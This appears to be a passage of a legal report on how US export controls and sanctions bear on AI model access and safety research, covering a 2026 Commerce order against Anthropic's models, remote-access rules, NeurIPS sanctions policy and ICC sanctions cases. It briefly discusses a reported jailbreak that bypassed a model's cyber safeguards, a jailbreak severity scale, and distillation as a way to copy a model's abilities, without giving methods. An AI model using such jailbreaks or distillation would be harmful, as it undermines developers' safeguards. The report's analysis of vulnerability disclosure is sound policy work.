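Anthropic objected that some narrow jailbreak can beat every developer's safeguards, so applying the same standard to everyone would halt almost every new release. This is a strong argument against a general rule requiring withdrawal after one narrow jailbreak, but a weaker one against a short pause for a model whose developer calls its hacking abilities unmatched. Anthropic also accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but asked for a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. A private letter sent on a Friday evening without reasons seems to fall short of that standard.

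### Whether a model is something BIS controls

Export rules restrict the transfer of items, so the Commerce Department first has to show that the model is an item. This is easiest to show for the weights of an unpublished US model, because they are a file that someone can copy and take abroad.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) explains that the rule created a control-list entry, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Published weights were exempt, and so were the weights of closed models less powerful than the best published ones. BIS believed that no existing model met the threshold.

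Exporters would have needed a licence to send controlled weights to any destination. BIS would normally have approved exports to a group of allies and partners that included Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, and refused most exports elsewhere, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have stifled American innovation. BIS stopped enforcing it immediately but did not formally rescind it until November 2026.

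Commerce was therefore not enforcing a listed control on weights when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, though BIS can also require licences for unlisted items. Lutnick's letter named the models but did not mention weights. The law firm Mayer Brown observes in an analysis on Mondaq (2026) that this would be the first time Commerce had treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996 and was not added with chatbots in mind.

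Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the exclusion for published software because Fable 5 was so widely available. But that argument is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's better defence, that users of a hosted model never receive the software. If the essay is right to argue this elsewhere, Anthropic has arguably not published the software. The exclusion would help even less with Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use.

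### Weights, outputs and access

Rozenshtein teaches law at the University of Minnesota and used to advise the Justice Department on national security. Three days after the order, before its text was public, he described three things that Commerce might be controlling. Who would be cut off depends greatly on which one it is.

| What the order controls | Who needs a licence to receive it | Main difficulty for the government |
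|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign employees who can reach them, and anyone abroad who gets a copy | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Dangerous outputs | Foreign users who get controlled information in an answer | Lutnick named the models, not particular outputs |
| Any access to the running model | Every foreign user and employee | BIS has long treated remote use of software as a service, not an export |

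A control on weights alone would not have affected public access to the model. It would also have kept some of Anthropic's own researchers away from the model when the government wanted a flaw fixed. Rozenshtein adds that, over time, such a control would make it very hard for US developers to recruit the foreign talent they depend on.

When the government controls a model's outputs, the case for banning all foreign use depends on how well the model's filters work. A ban achieves little if the filters reliably stop dangerous answers, but the government can defend one as a precaution if they don't, because nobody can tell in advance which conversation will produce a controlled answer. The dispute over the Amazon report therefore matters legally as well as technically.

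The operative sentence of the June letter, as quoted by Bloomberg, required a licence to export the models and did not mention remote use. Anthropic might have kept serving the public by arguing that this was not an export, but few companies would have taken that risk given what officials had demanded that afternoon and the penalties they threatened. Lutnick's second letter also suggests that the order probably covered remote use. It exempted more than 100 institutions that wanted to use Mythos 5, which they would hardly have needed if the order had covered only copies of the weights.

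### Whether remote use is a "release"

To treat access by a foreign person inside the United States as an export, the government has to show a release of technology or source code. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that chatting with a model is not a release, because the user sends a prompt and gets text back without seeing the model's weights, source code or design.

BIS's past advice supports this view. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that remote use of cloud software was not an export if the customer received no technology or source code. BIS wrote that the provider of computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". Companies have relied on the opinions ever since, and according to Mondaq's analysis, they were still on the bureau's website in 2026.

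The essay next compares a model's answers to object code, which the deemed-export rule excludes. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct something like the source code from object code, though slowly and with difficulty. The essay argues that if this possibility does not make sharing object code a controlled release, the possibility of reconstructing a model from its answers should not make sharing those answers one either. This argument works only for foreign persons in the United States, because sending object code abroad is still an export. For a user in Toronto, Anthropic has to rely on the fact that only the answer crosses the border.

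BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that "potential access" to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal anything. The Harvard Law Review essay applies this to models, arguing that a foreign user might one day extract something valuable from Fable 5, but nothing has been revealed until that happens.

Commerce would most likely respond to this by pointing to distillation, in which someone sends a model very many questions and trains another model on the answers, so that the copy acquires some of the original's abilities. Harvard Law Review points out that Anthropic has repeatedly accused foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek of doing this to its models. A company that makes this accusation cannot easily argue that chat access transfers no valuable technology.

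The risk of distillation, however, explains only part of the order. Distillation takes a massive number of queries, so a security researcher who asks Fable 5 forty questions is not distilling it. A control aimed at distillation could limit how many queries each customer can make, or apply only to customers connected with rival developers. It would not need to cover a Canadian employee of an American hospital.

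The other reply is that a model's answer can itself be technology, and an answer shown on a screen has plainly reached the user. The objection that access is only potential no longer applies once a foreign user can read a working exploit. The intrusion-software controls would be the natural basis for this theory.

But the theory supports a control on certain answers, and Lutnick restricted two whole models. He did not identify any controlled item that the models' answers would help someone build. There is also no answer to control until a foreign user asks a question, so before then the government would again have to rely on potential access. To justify the ban under this theory, the government would have to argue that dangerous answers were so likely, and the filters so poor, that blocking all foreign use was the only workable way to block the controlled answers. If Anthropic's tests are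 right, that is hard to argue for Fable 5. It is easier to argue for Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, though only selected partners could use that model anyway.

### Whether the cited provisions allow a worldwide ban

Even if remote use is an export, Commerce still needs a provision that lets it require a licence for every country, and Lutnick cited two.

Under section 744.22(b) of the EAR, BIS can tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence end use" or end user. The section concerns a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, and does not refer to users in Denmark. The government's best argument is that goods sent to a friendly country can be passed on, and that this is easier with an online service than with machinery. Semafor reported that US officials were worried about a Mythos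 partner with close links to China, apparently a South Korean telecoms company. Such a case shows that the risk is real and that officials can identify a risky recipient.

The Mondaq analysis finds a factual basis in the public record for a risk involving foreign military intelligence, given the models' reported abilities in cyberattacks, but no precedent for turning that risk into a licence requirement for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. Is-informed letters are usually much narrower. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the government regularly uses them to stop exports of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China who may be involved in weapons programmes.

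The other provision, section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, permits interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. It suits a worldwide order better because it is not tied to a list of countries, but it has a procedural weakness. On 18 June four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice steps that they read the statute as requiring before the department can treat a model as an emerging technology. They also asked about the evidence for the military-intelligence risk and whether other models with similar abilities would face the same test (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

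A month later, Kessler testified that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, because the State, Defense and Energy departments must review licence applications but not is-informed letters. His answer addresses section 744.22, but it does not settle what section 4817 requires before the Commerce Department identifies a technology as emerging. The government could argue that an interim control would be pointless if it had to wait for public notice. The challengers could reply that, if no notice is required, any order would count as interim until the department withdrew it. One of Anthropic's customers has sued partly on the ground that the order exceeded the department's statutory powers.

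Sanctions law would have given the government a broader term than "export" to work with, but also a greater obstacle. IEEPA covers "transactions", and OFAC already forbids supplying some cloud-based services to Russia. The obstacle is that Congress has barred the use of IEEPA to restrict informational materials, which might include a model's answers. OFAC also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

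### What Congress and BIS have done about remote access

Five months before the order, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would settle much of the argument. It would amend ECRA so that BIS could regulate remote access to controlled items as well as their export, re-export and transfer. The bill passed by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The bill's sponsors were mainly concerned with Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in data centres abroad. By mid-November it had not become law, and if the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

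The bill is some evidence that BIS lacks the power, since BIS itself had argued for it, though opponents of the June order go further and treat it as an admission. Legislators sometimes pass laws to confirm a power an agency already has, and one chamber's vote in 2026 cannot show what Congress meant when it passed ECRA in 2018.

In November 2026 BIS acted on chips without the bill, releasing an interim rule on remote access to advanced semiconductors, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes. An exporter of advanced chips now needs a licence if it knows they are going to a data centre that will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units on BIS's scale of processing performance, or roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips. The interim rule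 also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on weights.

The rule's legal theory differs from that of the June letter. BIS attaches the licence requirement to the hardware and treats a change to a forbidden use as a transfer of the chips, so it does not have to claim that the remote customer has received an export. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the rule also gives BIS a separate power to send is-informed letters, again about chips and related items. The rule does not cover a team that only tests a hosted model, but it may cover a company that rents enough chips to serve a model to Chinese customers, because suppliers have to look past the direct customer to the people for whom it trains or provides models, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.

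The June letters remain the main evidence of what Commerce believes it can do about access to models. Kessler told the House committee that developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". He was talking about companies that decline to follow a presidential order of 2 June 2026, which sets up a voluntary system for showing new models to the government up to 30 days before release. The system is less voluntary if companies that decline may receive a letter like Anthropic's. On the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners that the government had approved.

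BIS could make its position clearer without waiting for Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that the agency use 0Y521, a holding category on the control list, to publish the technical thresholds that concern it. Developers and testers would then know before they started work which models might be controlled.

### What the order meant for testers

The published terms of the June order contained no exception for safety research. Anyone who counted as a foreign person lost the right to use the models, whether they were attacking a system or repairing it. That included foreign staff at the UK's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, and Anthropic's own foreign researchers. The second letter restored the Anthropic researchers' access to Mythos 5 after two weeks, but not to Fable 5, the model with the reported flaw.

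Anthropic could apply for licences through BIS's online portal. Bloomfield and colleagues estimate that a first licence can take a month or more, but the order lasted eighteen days. A project that depended on Fable 5 would probably have had to wait for a political settlement.

If the invented team's US model had been Fable 5, the order would have covered the Canadian researcher and the Chinese student equally, even though the ordinary cyber controls treat them very differently. The head of the lab, a US citizen, could lawfully have continued alone, but Anthropic had shut off her account along with all the others. The team could have kept reading its saved transcripts, because the order applied to the models and old outputs remained under the usual rules.

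Repeating the experiment in July would have been harder because Fable 5 had returned with the new classifier, which Anthropic says also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. When the classifier blocks a request, the system notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. A tester who did not record those notices could mistake Opus 4.8's answers for Fable 5's. CyberScoop expected the change to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defensive security work.

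The episode may also make some researchers less willing to report flaws. A report normally leads to a repair, but this one reached the White House and ended with hundreds of millions of people losing a product. The order did not penalise the Amazon researchers, and testing is arguably meant to produce warnings that people act on. But Amazon is a large company with its own lawyers and a stake in Anthropic. A doctoral student who depends on a developer's goodwill might hesitate to report a flaw if she thought doing so could take the model offline, particularly if her foreign colleagues would be the last to regain access.

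Anthropic responded by opening a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It is also drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The current proposal scores a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion. An agreed scale could stop officials from treating a minor bypass as an emergency, provided someone other than the developer checks the score.

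Anthropic has also promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks. A researcher who reports one to the company can therefore expect officials to learn of it, even if she never contacts them.

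## Working with sanctioned or blacklisted organisations

US law may prevent a researcher from telling a Chinese company about a flaw in its model, depending on which US government lists the company is on. Researchers, journalists and conference organisers often confuse these lists, although one forbids almost all dealings with a company and another only stops Americans from trading its securities.

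### What each list forbids

The SDN List is the strictest US sanctions list because it bars nearly all dealings with a listed party, including free help. OFAC applies the same rules to any company in which listed parties together own half or more. The list mostly names people and organisations that the US government links to terrorism, drug trafficking, weapons programmes or hostile states, but it also includes officials of the International Criminal Court.

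The Entity List restricts what people send to an organisation. An entry can require a licence for every item subject to the EAR, including ordinary items that other Chinese customers can receive without one. The list does not forbid Americans from buying from the organisation, reading its papers or talking to its staff, as long as they do not pass on technology that is subject to the EAR.

OFAC also keeps a list of companies in what it calls the Chinese military-industrial complex. As *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026) explains, this list prohibits US persons only from trading the companies' public securities. The Defence Department has a separate list of Chinese military companies, which mainly limits what the department may buy. Huawei, the telecoms company, is on both lists and on the Entity List, but not on the SDN List.

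| List | Who keeps it | What it restricts | Effect on a free, private flaw report to a listed company |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDN List | OFAC | Nearly all dealings, including services | Probably needs a licence if written for the company |
| Entity List | BIS | Sending items subject to the EAR | Depends on what the report contains |
| Chinese military-industrial complex list | OFAC | Trading in public securities | None |
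| Chinese military companies list | Pentagon | Defence purchasing | None |

### Which lists Chinese AI developers are on

Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, closely resembles the hypothetical team's Chinese developer. BIS added ten companies in the Zhipu group to the Entity List in January 2025, writing in the Federal Register that they advance China's military modernisation through AI research.

Zhipu has continued to release models, publishing the weights of GLM-5.2 in June 2026 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify them. According to National Law Review, US government evaluators judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. The evaluators work for the Commerce Department, which also includes BIS, the agency that blacklisted Zhipu. Their work does not settle what private researchers may do, but it is consistent with the usual reading that the Entity List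 does not restrict testing.

DeepSeek is not on the Entity List. A government committee approved it for listing in 2025, but the administration held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to unnamed sources cited in The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026). BIS then added nobody to the list until November 2026, when it named seven companies linked to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud business.

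One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a subsidiary of Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. Fakti's *Nvidia scandal widens* reports that Alibaba called the listing a mistake. Alibaba itself has been on the Pentagon's list since June 2026 (Frontado, 2026, *US adds Alibaba, BYD and other Chinese tech champions*). A US researcher may therefore report a flaw to Alibaba more freely than to its subsidiary.

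The suspended rule on companies owned by listed organisations would change some of these answers. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) explains that the rule adds up the stakes of several listed owners. The rule extends restrictions only from an owner to the companies it owns, so the Apex listing would not affect Alibaba. But a Zhipu subsidiary that BIS has never named could come under the restrictions in January 2027 if BIS lets the suspension lapse.

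The November listings took effect as soon as the government put the rule on public display, before formally publishing it, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). A team that checked the list when its project began therefore needs to check it again on the day it sends anything.

### The exemption for informational materials

Some scholarly exchange with people and organisations on the SDN List is still allowed, because Congress excluded information from the president's sanctions powers. Under 50 U.S.C. 1702(b)(3), the president may not use IEEPA to regulate or prohibit, directly or indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials" in any format. The statute's examples include publications, films, photographs, artworks and news feeds. The exemption does not cover some exports restricted under other laws, including controls meant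 to stop the spread of weapons.

Congress passed the exemption for informational materials in 1988, after customs officers seized foreign books and magazines, and widened it in 1994. In 2020 two federal judges relied on it to block restrictions on TikTok, reasoning that the videos its users share are informational materials.

OFAC reads the exemption more narrowly. Its regulations protect only material "fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction, not marketing, consulting or substantive alterations to someone else's work. An American may therefore send a blocked company a finished paper on jailbreaks, but may not write one at the company's request.

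The government needs some limit of this kind because a consultant could otherwise sell advice to a blocked arms maker just by writing it down. Publishers reply that most books and papers develop through exchanges between authors and editors, so banning those exchanges indirectly bans the finished work, and the word "indirectly" in the statute supports their argument.

In 2003, OFAC told the IEEE, a US-based engineering society that publishes many journals, that it needed a licence to edit papers from Iran. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* reports that OFAC reversed itself in 2004, which allowed the society to continue reviewing and copy-editing papers from Iran, Iraq, Cuba, Libya and Sudan. Publishers and authors still sued over the remaining limits on substantive editing and collaboration.

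That December OFAC issued general licences for publishing, which anyone may use without applying. They allow Americans to commission, edit and co-write publications with authors in certain embargoed countries, now chiefly Iran and Cuba. They exclude work with those countries' governments, but not with universities and research institutes. They also exclude customised services that go beyond ordinary publishing, even those delivered as documents. An American could use the Iranian licence to write a paper on jailbreaks with a researcher at a university in Tehran, but not to audit an Iranian ministry's chatbot. Each licence applies to one country's sanctions programme, so the licences do not cover everyone on the SDN List.

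### When a talk becomes a service

Virgil Griffith, an American researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, which supports a widely used cryptocurrency system, went to prison over a cryptocurrency conference in North Korea. He spoke at the conference, held in Pyongyang in April 2019, after the State Department had refused him permission to travel there. US sanctions forbid Americans to export services to North Korea, even if the recipient is not on the SDN List.

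Griffith argued that the exemption and the First Amendment protected his talk because it was general and based on public information. Prosecutors alleged that North Korean officials had approved the topics in advance, and that he and others had taught the audience how cryptocurrency could help the country launder money and evade sanctions. He had also answered questions from people he understood to work for the North Korean government. Prosecutors said that after the conference he pursued plans to move cryptocurrency between North and South Korea.

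In January 2021 Judge P. Kevin Castel refused to dismiss the charge, leaving a jury to decide whether Griffith had provided a service. Griffith pleaded guilty that September to conspiring to violate IEEPA, so no jury decided the question. In April 2022 Castel sentenced him to 63 months in prison and a $100,000 fine, and later shortened the prison term.

Griffith's case is a weak precedent for punishing a public lecture alone, because he had been refused permission to go, knew who was listening, and made further plans that involved money. But it shows that public information can become part of a service when an expert selects it for an audience and explains how to use it. The Supreme Court accepted a similar idea in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, when it upheld a ban on training terrorist groups even in peaceful skills. A safety researcher who posts a paper that a blocked laboratory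 later reads therefore faces much less legal risk than one who answers that laboratory's questions.

OFAC now accepts that merely hosting a blocked speaker is not a service, but it previously took the opposite view. In 2022 the Foundation for Global Political Exchange, a US non-profit, asked to include five blocked people in a conference in Beirut. According to Reason, OFAC refused because it regarded "the provision of a platform" for them as a service, even though no money or goods would change hands. The foundation sued, arguing that the refusal exceeded OFAC's powers and violated the First Amendment.

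In November 2024 OFAC settled and withdrew the refusal. Morgan Lewis' *OFAC Signals Policy Change on Holding Conferences with Sanctioned Speakers* (2024) reports that OFAC no longer considers including such speakers to be a prohibited service by itself. WorldECR's *OFAC reverses stance on conference sanctions after free speech challenge* (2024) notes that this position applies when the event involves no financial transactions or other services. It does not help someone in Griffith's position, because he was teaching officials of an embargoed country, while the foundation wanted to hear from blocked people. Because the case settled, it also produced no court ruling that future defendants could cite.

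### The NeurIPS handbook

In March 2026, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, barred far more people than the law required. A Californian non-profit runs the conference, so US sanctions law applies even when it meets in Sydney. The handbook it published for authors and reviewers on 23 March originally described peer review, editing and publishing as services that US law forbade the non-profit to provide to people representing sanctioned institutions. The conference would therefore not accept their papers. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* reproduces the original passage, which linked to OFAC's Sanctions List Search.

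OFAC's search tool covers only OFAC's own lists, which include the SDN List and milder ones. A search for Huawei would therefore return a match, even though it concerned only trading in securities. The Wire China counted dozens of Chinese entities in the database, including the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk. *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* incorrectly reports that the tool also included BIS's Entity List. A machine-written summary beside Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) wrongly put Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC on the SDN List.

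On 25 March the China Computer Federation, a professional society, called on Chinese researchers not to submit papers to NeurIPS or review for it. Two days later the China Association for Science and Technology joined the boycott. According to The Standard, it stopped funding travel to the conference and would no longer count NeurIPS papers as research outputs in its funding programmes. Some researchers outside China also objected. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore with no tie to a listed institution, refused to review that year.

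NeurIPS backed down the same day. It apologised for linking to a tool that covered "a significantly broader set of restrictions" than it had to follow, and blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers (NeurIPS, 2026). But the association kept its measures in place, and a Chinese scientist told The Wire China that many of his peers had decided not to submit.

NeurIPS's corrected policy, *Institutional Eligibility*, accepts papers from institutions on OFAC's non-SDN lists but still seems stricter than the law clearly requires. It bars anyone the organisers reasonably believe is "affiliated with" an SDN, although OFAC does not automatically block a listed organisation's employees when they act for themselves. It also treats peer review as strictly prohibited, although OFAC allowed ordinary peer review of papers from embargoed countries in 2004. The policy also mistakenly places OFAC in the State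 Department instead of the Treasury.

A cautious lawyer could defend NeurIPS's exclusion policy, because no court has decided whether peer review for an SDN is a prohibited service, and an organisation can owe a civil penalty even if it didn't intend to break the law. A conference that excludes too many authors faces no penalty from OFAC, while the authors lose a publication. The boycott meant that exclusion also harmed NeurIPS, which depends on Chinese papers and reviewers. A smaller group of excluded researchers, such as Iranians, would have had much less influence. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, suggested to The Transmitter that the organisers could at least disclose whether they had asked OFAC for an exemption.

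### Huawei, the IEEE and technical standards

The IEEE had a similar dispute over the Entity List in 2019. After BIS listed Huawei that May, the society told its journals not to use Huawei employees as reviewers or editors. It feared that an unpublished manuscript might contain controlled technology, so that sending it to a reviewer at Huawei would be an export to a listed company. Chinese academics protested, and some resigned from editorial boards. The IEEE lifted the restriction within days, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules.

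*The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* describes the clarification as a finding that peer review is not a controlled "service". This is legally doubtful, because the relevant part of the EAR restricts items, not services. A better explanation is the exclusion for published information, which already covered drafts that authors send to reviewers in the hope of publication. If so, the IEEE had barred people from work the existing rules allowed.

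The Huawei listing caused longer-lasting problems for technical standards, such as the specifications that let different makers' phones connect, which engineers from rival companies draft together. A US engineer who explained an unpublished design in a meeting with Huawei staff might have exported technology, and some US companies held back from taking part.

In June 2020 BIS let companies release some less sensitive technology to Huawei for standards work without a licence. In September 2022 it extended this to every organisation on the Entity List and added some encryption items, and in July 2024 it widened the permitted activities. If a standards body took up the severity scale for jailbreaks that Anthropic and others are drafting, Zhipu's engineers could probably join the discussion under this rule.

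Caution about standards work had a better legal basis than NeurIPS's ban on Huawei, because the EAR could apply to what engineers told each other. NeurIPS had misread the law and could correct the mistake itself, but standards groups needed BIS to change the law. BIS took more than a year to do so, and US companies risked losing influence over standards in the meantime.

Supporters of an exception for AI flaw reports can point to this precedent. Their case is somewhat harder to make, because standards are usually open to everyone and US companies help write them, while a private flaw report goes first to the listed developer.

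### What the invented team may do

The invented team's Chinese developer is on the Entity List but not the SDN List. The table compares its position with what it would be if the developer were added to the SDN List.

| What the team does | Developer on the Entity List | Developer on the SDN List |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads the open weights | Lawful | Unclear |
| Tests them on its own machines | Lawful | Probably lawful if the download was |
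| Publishes its findings | Lawful | Lawful |
| Privately reports a flaw it will soon publish in full | Probably lawful | Unclear, and unlawful if the report counts as a service |
| Privately reports technology it will never publish | Needs a licence if the technology is subject to the EAR | Probably needs OFAC's permission, and may need BIS's |
| Takes payment or computing credits | Receiving them is lawful, but work sent in return may need a licence | Unlawful without a licence |

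The Entity List restricts transfers to a listed developer, whereas a team that downloads the developer's model for testing receives the weights from it. The AI Diffusion Rule could have brought a foreign model's weights under the EAR if the developer had trained them with US chips, as National Law Review explained before the rule was rescinded. But the rule exempted published weights, and BIS formally rescinded it in the November 2026 rule on remote access to chips, according to WilmerHale.

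Running the model on the university's machines sends nothing to the developer, but using the developer's website would send every prompt to a listed company. A plain question contains no technology, but an unpublished exploit pasted into the chat might, in which case the team would need a licence. The rules on sharing outputs within the team still apply.

If the developer were an SDN, it would be unclear whether the team could legally even download the weights. The team could argue that published weights are informational materials, but OFAC might treat them as property in which a blocked company still has an interest. The nearest guidance concerns Tornado Cash, a service that hid the origin of cryptocurrency payments. After blocking it in 2022, OFAC said that Americans could still copy, discuss and teach its open-source code. OFAC later removed Tornado Cash from the list and has not clearly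 extended this guidance to model weights.

Once the team publishes its findings, the EAR no longer covers them, so the developer may read them like anyone else. Sanctions law has much the same effect, because a finished paper is informational material.

A private report of a flaw contains no technology if it gives only success rates, but it may well contain some if it explains in detail why a safeguard fails and how to repair it. Sending that technology to Zhipu would require a licence even if it were on no control list, and BIS would probably refuse to grant one.

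The team's best protection is the fundamental research exclusion, because it is free to publish and plans to do so after 90 days. If everything in the report will appear in the paper, the team can argue that the EAR does not cover the report even before publication. That argument fails for any transcript they plan to withhold, and signing a confidentiality agreement with the developer would weaken the argument. BIS has issued no specific exception for AI flaw reports, so a careful university lawyer might still tell the team to wait.

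The law therefore gives the team a reason to publish first, which is usually worse for safety. Attackers learn about the flaw from a public post as soon as the developer does, whereas a private report gives the developer time to prepare a fix. Waiting is less useful for open weights than for a hosted model, since the developer cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded. The developer can still publish a better version and warn the companies that use the old one.

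The government has a reason not to exempt every such report. BIS listed Zhipu because of its alleged contribution to China's armed forces, and advice that makes a model more reliable may also make it more useful to them. An exception could reasonably cover a description of the flaw and the evidence needed to reproduce it, but not the team's help in redesigning the model. A follow-up call with the developer's engineers would be riskier than the report, because the team might explain unpublished techniques that will never appear in its paper.

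The team should also leave out its transcripts from the closed US model. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Anthropic linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Zhipu. If the team sent Zhipu a large file of the US model's answers for comparison, Zhipu could use it as training data, and sending it might breach the US developer's terms.

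**Taking payment or credits.** The Entity List does not prohibit Americans from receiving a listed company's money, but it can restrict what the team gives in return. A paid audit normally comes with a confidentiality clause, so the work would not qualify for the fundamental research exclusion and any technology in the final report would need a licence. An unconditional gift would not create this problem, though the lab might have to disclose it when applying for federal grants.

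Computing credits raise a similar issue. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) explains that BIS's November 2026 rule restricts supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. When a Chinese company gives credits to an American lab, the Chinese company is the supplier, and nothing in the Entity List forbids the lab to accept them. But if the lab uses the credits on the company's servers, it sends its prompts and code there. The team would do better to decline the credits and run the open weights on the university's machines.

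## Sanctions and visa bans aimed at individuals

The government can also act against a single person. Once OFAC puts her on the SDN List, colleagues who are not listed may have to stop working with her. A visa ban can keep a foreigner out of the country or force her to leave, but it restricts her American colleagues less, since they may still write papers with her by email.

Sanctions on people connected with the International Criminal Court (ICC) are the most litigated example. The ICC is based in The Hague and tries people for war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. It has 125 member countries, not including the United States.

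### What Executive Order 14203 forbids

In November 2024 the ICC issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. President Trump responded with Executive Order 14203, *Imposing Sanctions on the International Criminal Court* (2025). He wrote that neither the United States nor Israel had ever accepted the court's jurisdiction, and that its actions exposed American personnel to "harassment, abuse, and possible arrest". He therefore declared a national emergency under IEEPA.

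The order blocked the property of Karim Khan, then the ICC's prosecutor, and let the secretary of state add other foreigners to the list. The secretary can list a foreigner for taking part in a prosecution that the order targets, or just for providing services to someone already listed. Americans cannot be listed under this order, but they may not provide services to or for the benefit of a listed person, or receive services from one. An American who breaks this rule faces IEEPA's usual fines and prison terms.

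The order counts anyone lawfully in the United States as a US person. A Chinese student at an American university therefore must obey the services ban, but the secretary of state cannot list her while she is lawfully in the country. The order also bars listed people, their spouses and children, and the ICC's employees from entering the United States.

Executive Order 14203 does not define "services". OFAC's July 2025 regulations included six general licences, according to Willkie's *OFAC publishes regulations to implement ICC-related EO 14203* (2025), but did not define the word either.

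By August 2026 the government had sanctioned Khan, both deputy prosecutors, a senior trial lawyer and nine of the court's 18 judges. It had also sanctioned Francesca Albanese, a United Nations expert on the Palestinian territories, and three Palestinian human rights groups. This list comes from Just Security's *New International Criminal Court Sanctions and the Threat to U.S. Democracy*, by Lisa Davis, a law professor who had sued over the order. In October the government extended the sanctions to the entire court, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Permanently Bars Trump From Penalizing Groups Working With the ICC*.

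### What the American plaintiffs stopped doing

Matthew Smith runs a human rights organisation that had given the ICC evidence of crimes against the Rohingya, a persecuted minority in Myanmar. After Trump signed the executive order, Smith held back evidence that the head of the ICC's Myanmar investigation had asked for, and dropped plans to bring a delegation to The Hague, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine's *Order on Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025). His co-plaintiff, the lawyer Akila Radhakrishnan, stopped helping Afghan partners send the ICC evidence of sexual crimes by the Taliban.

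Davis and Gabor Rona, another law professor, sued in New York. Davis had been advising Khan on crimes of gender persecution but stopped, withdrew a forthcoming publication and cancelled a podcast appearance. Rona abandoned briefs and blog posts, stopped helping students find internships at the court, and said he no longer expressed certain opinions about it in his classes.

Plaintiffs have a reason to stress their losses, but the government did not dispute the facts in the New York case, and an outsider could check some of them, such as the withdrawn publication. None of the four was on a sanctions list, but they stopped because the people they advised were. Much of what they gave up had nothing to do with Israel or American soldiers.

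### What the courts held for Americans

Rona had already won a similar case. In 2020 Trump sanctioned two ICC officials, including Khan's predecessor, under an order with an identical services ban. Rona, three other law professors and a law centre challenged the order in *Open Society Justice Initiative v. Trump*. In 2021 Judge Katherine Polk Failla granted a preliminary injunction, which protects plaintiffs while their case continues.

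Failla reasoned that the order restricted the plaintiffs' speech only if that speech benefited one of the two officials, so whether they could speak depended on the purpose of their speech. Such a rule must pass strict scrutiny, which requires the government to prove that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. She thought the order would probably fail because it banned help on every subject, not just the investigation of Americans. The government did not appeal, and President Biden revoked the order later that year.

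Judge Nancy Torresen reached a similar result in *Smith v. Trump* on 18 July 2025. She did not decide whether strict scrutiny applied, because she thought the 2025 order would probably fail even an easier test. That test asks whether a rule restricts substantially more speech than necessary. The government had not explained how evidence about Myanmar or the Taliban would put Americans or Israelis at risk. She barred the government from penalising the two plaintiffs for speech-based services to the ICC. The government moved to dismiss the case that September, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Smith v. Trump* (2025), and the case was still pending in August 2026.

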